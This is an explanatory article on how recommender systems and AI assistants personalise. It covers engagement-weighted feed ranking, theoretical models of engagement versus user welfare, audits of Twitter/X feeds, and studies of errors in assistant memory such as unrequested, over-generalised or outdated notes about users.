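# The limits of personalisation in AI assistants and recommender systems

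## How recommender systems and assistants adapt to a person

Personalisation means changing a system's output based on information it holds or infers about the user. Recommender systems, which select and order items such as posts, films or products, do this on a large scale, so two people who open the same video site see different front pages. AI assistants, conversational systems that use a language model to answer questions and carry out tasks, have begun to do it too, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers.

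Personalisation is useful because nobody can browse a catalogue of a million songs, and a dinner suggestion is more helpful if it allows for a nut allergy. But the software adapts to a profile of the person, built from clicks, ratings and old conversations, which can be wrong or leave out what matters. Where the profile fails depends a good deal on how the software builds it.

### From the "Daily Me" to assistants with memory

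Elaine Rich created the first recommender system, Grundy, in 1979. Users answered questions, and Grundy sorted them into classes, which Rich called stereotypes, and suggested books to suit each class. Nicholas Negroponte, founder of the MIT Media Lab, gave the idea its best-known name in *Being Digital* (1995), where he described the "Daily Me", a virtual newspaper made to fit one reader's tastes. Students at the Media Lab were already building one, called Fishwrap. People soon worried that such readers would see only what they already agreed with, a problem later known as the filter bubble.

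Grundy relied on what people told it. In the 1990s, research groups such as GroupLens worked out how to predict a person's tastes from other people's ratings. Shops, music services and social networks later built on that approach.

Assistants began to personalise much later than recommender systems. At first, OpenAI's assistant, ChatGPT, kept nothing from one conversation to the next. In April 2024 the company launched memory, meaning notes or past conversations that an assistant keeps and reuses in later sessions. The first version usually needed a strong cue to store anything, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 account of the feature's development. Free users got memory in September 2024, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. In April 2025 the company added a background process, called dreaming,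 that writes notes from past chats without a request from the user. A rebuilt version began to reach paying users in the United States in June 2026, with free users to follow within weeks. It produces something close to a user profile, a stored summary of a person's traits, circumstances and preferences.

The other large companies began offering more personalised assistants at about the same time. From February 2025, Google's Gemini could refer to past chats, and that April Microsoft's head of AI wrote that its Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are", as Gaertner recounts in *A Durable Synthesis of You* (2026). By the end of April, Meta was advertising its own assistant as "built to get to know you". Companies were now promising more than OpenAI had in February 2024, when it first announced memory and said users would not have to repeat information. In March 2026, Google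 added a tool that lets people transfer their stored memories to Gemini from a rival assistant.

These products reach a large share of the world's internet users. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). In October, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable because one is weekly and the other monthly, and both include people who have memory switched off.

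### How a recommender chooses

A recommender starts from a log of who opened, liked, bought or skipped which item, and when. The log can be arranged as a table with a row for every user and a column for every item. Nearly all of the cells are empty, because even the most active user has interacted with only a small fraction of the items. The recommender's task is to predict what belongs in the empty cells.

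Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of other people, assuming that those who agreed in the past will agree again. The music service Last.fm used this method, playing each listener songs that people with similar listening habits often played. Its rival Pandora compared the songs themselves, using a list of some 450 musical attributes. Collaborative filtering needs no description of the items, but it works poorly for new users and for songs that nobody has played yet. Most recommenders now combine the two approaches.

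Matrix factorisation is the classic form of collaborative filtering. It gives each user u a short list of numbers, the vector pᵤ, and each item i a vector qᵢ of the same length. The predicted response is their dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

score(u, i) = pᵤ · qᵢ = pᵤ₁qᵢ₁ + pᵤ₂qᵢ₂ + … + pᵤₖqᵢₖ

Suppose the vectors have two entries and a user's is (0.9, 0.2). A film at (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and a film at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, so the first film goes higher on her page. The vectors come from training, which starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the squared gap between score and recorded response, (rᵤᵢ − pᵤ · qᵢ)², summed over the cells that hold a record. A penalty on large numbers keeps the vectors from merely reproducing the recorded responses. The entries have no labels, although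 an analyst may notice afterwards that documentaries tend to have a high first entry.

Newer systems compute the user and item vectors with neural networks, but they still place both in one space. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) describes the general approach, which measures the affinity between users and items by a dot product, an angle or a distance, and matches each user with the item of greatest affinity.

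A social media feed needs a further step, because people can respond to a post in many ways. The dot product typically serves to fetch some hundreds of candidates. A second model then estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this user will take each of several actions, and the feed ranks the posts by a weighted sum:

S(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ · P(a | u, i)

Here P(a | u, i) is the predicted probability that user u takes action a on item i, and wₐ is the weight the operator gives that action. Most of these actions are engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time.

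A hypothetical example shows how much a feed's ranking depends on the weights given to each predicted action. Two posts compete for the top of one person's feed. One is a friend's holiday photograph, with a predicted 20% chance that the user likes it, 2% that they reply and 1% that they hide it. The other is a quarrel about parking, with predicted chances of 6%, 8% and 5% for the same three actions.

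| Weights (like, reply, hide) | Photograph | Parking quarrel | Top of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.22 | 0.14 | Photograph |
| 1, 5, 0 | 0.30 | 0.46 | Parking quarrel |
| 1, 5, −10 | 0.20 | −0.04 | Photograph |

All three rows use the same predictions about the user. If hiding a post has no weight, the quarrel ranks above the photograph once a reply counts for more than about 2.3 likes, and someone at the platform sets that ratio. So a feed can predict a person's behaviour perfectly and still put a post at the top that she would rather not have seen. The platform then logs her response to that post and uses it in the next round of training.

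### How an assistant adapts

An assistant has no catalogue to rank. It can adapt to a person through the text that goes into its language model or through changes to the model itself.

The simpler way to adapt an assistant to a person is to change the text in its prompt, which usually contains far more than the user's question. Before the model runs, other software adds the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any stored profile or notes that seem relevant to the request. LLMrefs' *How ChatGPT memory works, reverse engineered* places stored facts about the user and brief notes on recent chats between the instructions and the current conversation, though it is an unofficial reconstruction and its details are uncertain. The model is the same for everyone, so without this stored information the user would get roughly the same answer as a stranger.

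According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may draw on past chats, saved memories, uploaded files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions (standing guidance that the user writes), depending on plan and region. It searches this history only when stored context seems likely to improve a reply, and it may also use what it finds to word a web search. For example, if a user once mentioned liking Thai food, that may affect the reply when they ask what to have for lunch, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*.

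OpenAI also published a more demanding example, in which a user asked what equipment they needed for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gave a general checklist and left the user to work out which parts were compatible. With memory, it based its answer on the user's own camera, housing and flash units, named a specific trigger for one of the flashes, and warned that probably no single trigger would work with both. OpenAI chose this example to advertise the feature, so it shows memory at its best and doesn't show how often memory helps.

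The alternative is to train parameters for one user. Parameters are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how a model turns a prompt into an answer. Large models have billions of them, and retraining them all for each person would be absurdly expensive, so a common approach freezes the shared model and trains a small addition to it. If W is one of the model's tables of parameters, user u gets

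Wᵤ = W + BᵤAᵤ

where Bᵤ and Aᵤ are two narrow tables trained on that user's writing, ratings or choices between answers. A table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner width of 8, the personal addition holds 65,536, or 0.4% of that. It plays much the same part as the user vector in a recommender, a compact set of numbers that training fits to one person's record.

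A user can read a stored note that says "vegetarian" and delete it. When the same preference is encoded in 65,536 trained numbers, nobody can pick it out, and removing it generally means retraining the numbers without the data it was learned from. Some notes are mistaken or out of date, though, and the software must pick the right ones for each request.

Training a model on users' conversations differs from both methods because it changes the shared model in the same way for everyone. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts if the user keeps the setting that allows this turned on.

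### Four senses of what a person wants

Recommender systems and assistants both aim at what the user wants, which can mean several things. If a woman orders pad thai from a delivery app four days a week, her revealed preference, which others infer from her behaviour, is for pad thai. If she says when asked that she would like to eat more salad, that is her stated preference. Her considered preference is what she would want after reflection and with the relevant information. If her doctor warned her about her blood pressure and she then learned how much salt the noodles contain, she might think it over and settle on pad thai every Friday and soup on the other days, which differs from both her orders and her stated preference.

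Her welfare is how well off she is, including her health, her enjoyment of lunch and the money she has left at the end of the month. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare is just getting what one would want on reflection. Even if it is, nobody can infer her welfare from an order history, because the soup she ordered might be dull and do nothing for her blood pressure.

The simplest mathematical models of recommendation reduce all of this to one number. Boutilier and colleagues deliberately start their paper this way, equating a user's affinity for an item with the utility she gets from it. They also assume that the system's estimates are accurate, that tastes stay fixed, and that the model works equally well for items unlike any in its data. Under those assumptions, the best policy is to show each user whatever has the highest score. They then explain why the assumptions fail. A real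 system can only estimate preferences from incomplete information, and what a user gets out of a service depends less on any single item than on long use, during which her circumstances change and she discovers new things.

Evidence about personalisation can concern what people do, what they say they prefer, or whether they are better off. If a new ranking leads a user to order more often, the company has learned that she uses the app more. A survey in which she says she likes the ranking is evidence of her stated preference. To find out whether the ranking leaves her better off, someone has to measure how she is doing and compare that with how she would have been doing without it.

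### Compared with what?

The measured benefit of personalisation depends on the baseline, the alternative with which a study compares a personalised system. The baseline can be a random selection, a popularity ranking that is the same for everyone, a chronological feed, or a generic model with no information about the user. Suppose people click on 12% of personalised recommendations, 10% of the items on a bestseller list and 2% of items drawn at random. Personalisation then raises the click rate sixfold compared with random selection, but only by a fifth compared with the bestseller list. Only the comparison with the bestseller list indicates what a service gains by tailoring its recommendations to each user.

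Chronological feeds are an especially awkward baseline for measuring the effects of personalisation, because they differ from algorithmic feeds in other ways too. A chronological feed usually shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. An algorithmic feed often adds posts from other accounts and ranks everything by predicted engagement, using predictions based on the user's own record. If people become angrier after switching from one feed to the other, the cause could be the posts from accounts they don't follow, a heavy weight on replies, or the personal predictions, and the comparison alone cannot separate these causes. The chronological feed is also personalised to some extent, since the user's list of followed accounts determines what is in it.

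A cleaner experiment would keep the pool and the weights and replace only the personal predictions with averages over all users:

S₀(i) = Σₐ wₐ · P(a | i)

If everyone in an experiment's comparison group saw the same items in the same order, any difference from the personalised feed would come from the use of information about the individual. A legislator deciding whether platforms must offer a chronological feed faces a broader question. They have good reason to study the whole switch from a personalised feed to a chronological one, provided that nobody reports the result as the effect of personalisation.

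An assistant's memory can be tested by having one model answer the same question with memory on and with memory off. OpenAI instead compares its 2026 memory system with those of 2024 and 2025. One of its tests scores the model on whether it correctly uses a fact about the user. Better scores there mean that the newer system recalls and applies such facts more reliably than the older ones, but they don't show how much the user gains over having no memory at all. Even the on-and-off comparison may overstate the benefit of memory, because users without it can supply the facts themselves. The photographer could have typed the names of his camera, housing and flashes into the question. Memory may have saved him only that typing, unless he would not have thought to mention his equipment.

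## Why clicks and watch time do not show what people want

Feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement treat revealed preferences as what people want. The two often match. Someone who watches every video about sourdough probably likes sourdough. But people also click and watch more than they meant to, and a log of their behaviour looks the same either way. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied the bowl of crisps. The host may think the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping that someone will move the bowl.

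Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform whose operator wants only to make users happy. The operator can still make them worse off, because the logs record how long people stayed but not what they got out of it. People often blame regrettable feeds on the money platforms earn from attention, but the model leaves that motive out.

### A session under divided control

The model splits each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 deliberates, looks ahead, and decides whether to open the app at all. Only system 2's gains and losses count as the user's utility. Items arrive one after another, and four quantities describe a session:

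- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

A session then has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user gains v̄ − W per item on average, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items. After that she would like to stop, but she can't until an item fails to tempt system 1. The expected number of extra items is p + p² + p³ + …, which adds up to p/(1 − p), and each of them costs her W and gives her nothing. The expected length T and utility S of a session are therefore

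T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, system 2 sees this coming and the user stays away, so T and S are both zero.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a woman opens an app to see one message from her sister. The message is worth 4 to her after subtracting the value of her time, and she wants nothing else (q = 0). Each further item leaves her 0.5 worse off.

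| Chance that impulse continues the session (p) | Average items per visit | Value of a visit | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +4 | Visits |
| 0.5 | 2 | +3.5 | Visits |
| 0.8 | 5 | +2 | Visits |
| 0.89 (exactly 8/9) | 9 | 0 | Could go either way |
| 0.9 | 10 | −0.5 | Stays away |

At p = 0.8 she sees four items she didn't come for and loses 2 of the 4 points she gained from the message. At p = 0.9 she would see nine and lose 4.5 points, so she would be better off deleting the app and phoning her sister.

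The operator can see only the second column. As the content gets more tempting, sessions grow from one item to two, five and nine, so every change looks like an improvement until the user stops visiting altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and they prove that when only p changes, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. Sessions get longer as p rises for as long as a visit is worth anything to her, so an operator who wants longer sessions will keep raising p until a visit is worth nothing.

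Studying session lengths more carefully wouldn't help. Consider a second user who is never impulsive (p = 0), whose interest survives each item with probability 0.8, and who also gains 4 from every item she wants. Her sessions have the same average length, five items, and the same mix of long and short sessions as the first user's, but they are worth 20 on average instead of 2.

Tempting content is often good as well. If the value of the first item in the illustration rises with p, from 4 when p is 0 towards 12 as p approaches 1, the user does best at p = 0.75. She then sees four items and a visit is worth 8.5, more than twice what she got from content with no pull. An operator who maximises engagement raises p further, until she sees about 24 items and the value of her visit falls back to zero.

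Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for the user, the engaging content is either more moreish or holds her interest for longer while giving her less value per item. The second case can happen without impulsiveness, for instance when someone has to sit through six instructional videos because the platform didn't show her the short one that answers her question. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

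The model is theoretical, so it can't be used to measure how much of a real feed is salad. It assumes that users correctly predict what an average visit will be worth to them. Users who are too optimistic would keep returning to an app that makes them worse off, so real users may not leave as abruptly as they do in the model. The model also leaves out habits, through which using an app today can change what someone wants tomorrow. Judging what is good for users by system 2's preferences is debatable too, because a man who laughs at cat videos for half an hour and later calls it a waste of time may be undervaluing the laughter.

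### A click does not record how much something matters

Engagement can mislead even when users have perfect self-control, because a click shows that a person chose something but not how much it mattered to them. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, study a service that offers two items on each visit. The user takes whichever she likes better, or neither. Popular items are worth about 1 to everybody. Niche items are worth (1 − f)/f to a small share f of users and −1 to everyone else, so their average value across all users is zero. If one user in a hundred is an enthusiast, for example, niche items are worth 99 to each enthusiast. These values also vary randomly, so people occasionally pick an item of a kind they don't generally like.

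The service doesn't know which users are enthusiasts. By the formulas in the paper, a page with two popular items gets a click on about 84% of visits. Replacing one of them with a niche item lowers this to about 76% for an ordinary user and raises it to almost 100% for the rare enthusiast. Her click rate rises by only 16 percentage points, but her enjoyment per visit rises from about 1.9 to about 99. Besbes and colleagues prove that if enthusiasts are rare enough, a service that maximises clicks should never show anyone a niche item. The service will then never find out who would have loved niche items, and enthusiasts will look satisfied because they still click on popular items most of the time.

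They propose first showing each user a risky niche item next to a popular one. After each choice, the service updates its estimate of how likely the user is to be an enthusiast. It keeps showing both kinds of item as long as the estimate is at least as high as it was at the start. If the estimate drops below that, the service shows only popular items from then on. When enthusiasts are extremely rare, passing over the niche item on a single visit ends the trial, so most people go through it only once. Those users can usually still find something to click on because the popular item is there too.

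How much engagement the mixture loses depends on how much the service values future visits. If only the present visit counts, the mixture loses 10.6% of engagement and raises average utility by 29.3%. If each visit counts 99% as much as the one before, it loses 0.12% of engagement and raises average utility by 53.4%. Besbes and colleagues take this as evidence that services could serve their users much better with almost no loss of engagement, and without measuring utility.

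The 53% is an average, though, and all of the gain goes to a tiny group whom the model assumes to be enormously enthusiastic. Everyone else gets about a quarter less from the trial visit than from a page of popular items. No recommender can settle whether one person's 99 should outweigh many people's small losses. In simulations with a wider range of tastes and a service that knew less in advance, the same conflict between clicks and utility appeared when people who liked niche items were rare enough. The case for showing people a few risky items is good, but the size of the benefit depends on how many hidden enthusiasts a real catalogue has.

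### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

These models show how engagement can differ from utility. To find out whether people want what an engagement-ranked feed gives them, researchers have to ask them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Twitter's ranking at the time combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

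In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each person, and covered the page so that nobody saw them early. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. They judged each author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the opposing side, and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

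The table gives the main differences in units of standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely ratings varied in the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium.

| Rating | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
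| Hostility to the opposing political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's feelings towards the opposing side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

An earlier version of *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that 62% of the political tweets the algorithm chose expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, labelled the tweets much as the readers did, so the pattern doesn't depend on readers being oversensitive.

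Milli and colleagues expected the algorithmic feed to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test which rankings bring people back. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

In the two rows about what readers wanted, people preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but by a margin few would notice. Yet the algorithm had a large effect on use. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises public evidence and a workshop with specialists from seven platforms, reports that users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. For political tweets, readers' preferences and their use point in opposite directions, since they liked the algorithm's selection less than a plain list of the latest posts.

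The audit has some weaknesses. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated twenty tweets one at a time, which is not how people normally use Twitter. The chronological baseline also makes it impossible to separate the effect of the personal predictions from that of the rest of the ranking. The ratings are momentary reactions, which are weak evidence of lasting effects, although Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) later found in a field experiment that switching on X's algorithmic feed shifted some political opinions.

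### The values people hold and the posts they answer

Asking people about single tweets can miss what they care about more generally, since someone might turn down an angry tweet because she is tired. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) instead compared X's feed with people's values. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X filled in a standard questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts each person followed and recorded which ones the "For You" feed promoted. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

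They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. People choose accounts that broadly suit them, and the correlation between their own values and the values in posts from accounts they followed averaged 0.30. The correlation between their own values and the values that the algorithm tended to promote was −0.15. Both figures cover only posts from followed accounts, so strangers' posts cannot explain the difference. The algorithm favoured posts about tradition, obeying rules and the security of society, and held back posts about caring for others and protecting nature.

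The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. When Epstein and colleagues repeated the study, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). The claim that X's feed goes against everybody's values would therefore be too strong.

Their explanation is that people engage with posts in different ways. Participants' likes and reposts correlated with their values (0.22 to 0.41), but their replies hardly did (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). People tend to like posts they agree with and argue with posts they don't. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement in the study, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. With that weighting, a few arguments can affect the ranking more than many likes. Someone who replies to infuriating posts is then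 shown more of them, and so has more to reply to.

This account is plausible, but the study doesn't prove it. The researchers only observed people's feeds and didn't change them. Their data on individual behaviour cover 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, so the finding about replies probably depends on about 65 data points. The amplification scores also appear to be averages over the whole sample. If so, the −0.15 means that the feed's general tendencies conflict with the typical user's values, which is a weaker claim than saying that the feed is tailored to show each person what they dislike.

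After the paper appeared in August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave it some support. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to what users call ragebait, and that angry replies had caused people to see more of it, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He added that in July the company had multiplied the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts by 15, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. That figure is Bier's own, but if it is roughly right, the feed has changed greatly since Epstein and colleagues measured it, and changing one weight did a lot of good.

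### Would it be better to ask?

The obvious response is to rank by what people say they want, which Milli and colleagues tried on their own data. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the top ten. The new feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, and contained less hostility between political sides.

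But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The feed was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. The algorithm had been showing people more of these than the chronological feed did (16% of political tweets against 11%, according to the earlier version of the paper). So a feed built from stated preferences may be more pleasant partly because it shows readers less that they disagree with. Readers of that feed didn't feel measurably better about the other side than readers of the algorithm's feed.

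It is unclear how far this would carry over to a real platform. Half of the twenty tweets came from the engagement ranking, which may have left few civil posts by opponents to choose from. Milli and colleagues also found that breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets removed much of the hostility without narrowing the feed. On Facebook, however, Agan and colleagues had earlier found that ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people of the user's own race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own group by reflex when it comes to race and religion, but more deliberately in politics.

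Ranking by values raises the same worry. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built controls that let people set how much weight a feed gives to each value. In two experiments with 141 and 250 participants, the resulting feeds matched people's values and looked very different from feeds ranked by engagement. Epstein and some of his co-authors also worked on the study, but he told 404 Media that feeds in which people see only their own values would be "a very scary and dark reality". Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) quotes his colleague Michael Bernstein as wanting a balance between confrontation and flattery.

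What users say they want also depends partly on how they are asked. In the experiment behind *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people who described what they wanted in an interview preferred the resulting feed to a baseline 48% of the time, and the baseline 29% of the time. People who entered their wishes in a structured form were split almost evenly, preferring the resulting feed 33% of the time, the baseline 28% of the time, and having no preference the rest of the time.

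Recommendations also affect people differently depending on whether they target what people actually want or what they would ideally want. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares the two. People clicked more on recommendations for what they actually wanted and enjoyed them more. With recommendations for what they ideally wanted, they felt better off and thought their time was better spent, and they were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. Ideal preferences are probably closer to considered preferences, though people who report feeling better off could be mistaken.

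Economists have long distrusted people's answers about what they want. People may say what they think the researcher hopes to hear, or describe the person they would like to be, and then do something else. They may also be bored after answering questions about fifteen tweets. Integrity Institute's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that platforms got mixed results when they asked users directly about their preferences. The platforms often found that people say they like nudity, bad language and partisan attacks, and also click on them.

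### What behaviour is good for

The abundance of behavioural data is a large practical advantage. Everyone who opens an app leaves a record, but very few people fill in a survey about a given post, so a platform that ranks by survey answers has to predict the missing ones. Cunningham and colleagues write that one company at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means that the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation. Past behaviour also predicts what people will do next better than ratings do. In PRISM-X, a study of personalised AI assistants, ratings and behaviour agreed only weakly.

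Surveys have one statistical advantage over engagement data, which is that a platform can put its questions to a random sample of users and posts, whereas a small and untypical minority often produces most of the clicks and comments. A few thousand answers may be far too few to rank a feed, but plenty to check whether a change that raised engagement also raised satisfaction. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend using surveys this way, and Milli and colleagues also want to use stated preferences alongside engagement data.

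Some kinds of behaviour are also more informative than others. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) judge each kind by how well it indicates that the user values the content, how accurately a model can predict it, and how easily creators can manipulate it. Specialists at the workshop thought that saving a post, following its author or writing a long comment were better predictors of whether users would come back than quick reactions were. The results from X are a reason for caution about long comments, which may be written in anger.

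The effect of a ranking change on usage can reverse over time. When YouTube reduced the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. Facebook saw the reverse when it removed some quality checks for a random group of users, whose activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. The two-part user in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues would behave in much this way, because system 1 decides whether to watch one more video but system 2 decides whether to open the app tomorrow. Return visits are therefore better evidence of what she wants than the length of any one visit. The model also suggests a simple test, which is to insert a short break into the feed. If many people leave once they have a chance to think, they were probably watching on impulse.

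Engagement ranking does fairly well by this standard. Several platforms have kept some users on largely chronological feeds for months or years, and those users came back less often than people with the normal ranking. That is a serious argument against the view that ranked feeds merely trap people, because users decide to open the app before they see the feed. But coming back shows only that a visit seems better to the user than no visit. The woman in the worked example opens the app just as reliably when a visit is worth 0.1 to her as when it is worth 4, so an operator who tracked only her returns would not notice a fall in that value until she stopped coming.

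## How assistants misread the people they remember

An assistant with memory has the user's own words, which a feed's log of clicks lacks. If a woman tells it that she wants to eat less salt, it doesn't need to guess her preference from her lunch orders. But before her remark affects a later answer, software turns it into a note, stores the note, and checks whether it is relevant to a new request. The language model then works the note into a reply.

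Errors can enter at each step. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who typed "Give me bands like Nirvana". ChatGPT then saved the note "User likes Nirvana." That was a reasonable guess, but a father whose daughter had just taken up the guitar might have typed the same words for her without liking the band himself.

### Turning remarks into notes

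Dash and colleagues studied 80 regular ChatGPT users who had obtained copies of their data under European data protection law and donated them to research. ChatGPT had stored memories about 65 of them, 2,050 in all. For 96% of the memories, the user had not asked ChatGPT to remember anything. The researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed a few, but ChatGPT clearly stored most of the memories without being asked.

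About half of the memories (52%) contained psychological information, such as one user's fear of failure in major career decisions. Nearly three-quarters of these memories recorded desires, a category that covers preferences, wishes and goals.

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of ChatGPT's memories are directly grounded in the user's history, but this figure overstates how closely the memories reflect what people said. It measures how many of a memory's words also appear in the history, which included memories that ChatGPT had written earlier. When the researchers compared each memory with only the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47%.

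In the other, more informative test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified 77% of the memories as stated or paraphrased from the history, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported memories came from uploaded files that GPT-4o had no access to, so entirely invented memories seem rare. OpenAI has since rebuilt the memory feature, so the rates may have changed.

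Most research on personalisation uses invented users, which makes writing notes about people look easier than it is. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, instead collected 550 real conversations from 50 people and had human annotators judge each step of personalisation. In the first step, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extracted lasting facts about users from real and synthetic conversations. The annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts when the conversations were real.

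GPT-5.4 then sorted the 1,225 cases that annotators had marked as uncertain. In 53.9% of them, Llama had generalised too far, for example by concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. In 20.3%, the excerpt contained no evidence for the supposed fact. In 16.1%, Llama had treated the content of a task as a fact about the person, for example by recording that a user had five years of marketing experience because a fictional cover letter mentioned it. Real conversations probably produce more of these errors because people use assistants to write fiction, answer other people's emails and settle arguments about things they don't much care about.

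The annotators didn't know the users, so they could judge whether the evidence supported a note but not whether the note was true. A note that someone is learning French may be true even if the only evidence is one translation request. The annotators also agreed with one another only modestly.

Software can also record the assistant's own suggestion as the user's preference. In a test case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors rather than by celebrities. The user ignored this and asked when her passport expired. A memory tool called LangMem recorded that she preferred author-narrated audiobooks, citing a choice she had never made. When she later asked for another audiobook, all four AI agents in the test followed the supposed preference without checking. One case doesn't show how common this error is, but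 a user would have trouble noticing it because the agent would seem attentive.

### When a true note goes out of date

Even an accurate note records only what someone wanted at the time. A man who asks for a marathon plan in March may have a bad knee by June, although Dash and colleagues class desires as relatively durable. He will probably mention the knee when it comes up, but he has no reason to correct a note he may not know exists.

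In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) test whether models notice when a user's preferences change. They generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Sometimes a life event changed what a user preferred, and the user mentioned the event but not the new preference. One user liked Socratic discussion but came to prefer direct frameworks after she became a chief executive. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model must choose from five answers, including one that suits her old preference.

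The best of the 25 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. When a preference had changed, all 25 models tended to err towards the outdated one. Two of the newest models did no better when given only the relevant conversations, so the models had not simply lost track of the relevant passage. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised these two models' accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points.

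Li and colleagues made the test deliberately hard by keeping only questions that five models had got wrong without the history, so the scores don't measure how often assistants make this mistake in daily use.

Another study found a much wider gap, according to Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026). The study's nine models answered 27,720 questions and were nearly perfect when users stated a change outright, but they caught only 2.2% to 13.3% of the changes that an event implied, compared with 93.3% for people. Barlark is an AI-written commentary site, so these second-hand figures deserve more caution than those from HorizonBench. It also reports that accuracy rose by 52 percentage points when the researchers presented the material as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation, but that the models then began to override preferences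 users had stated explicitly. If that is right, the very low scores depend heavily on how the researchers presented the questions.

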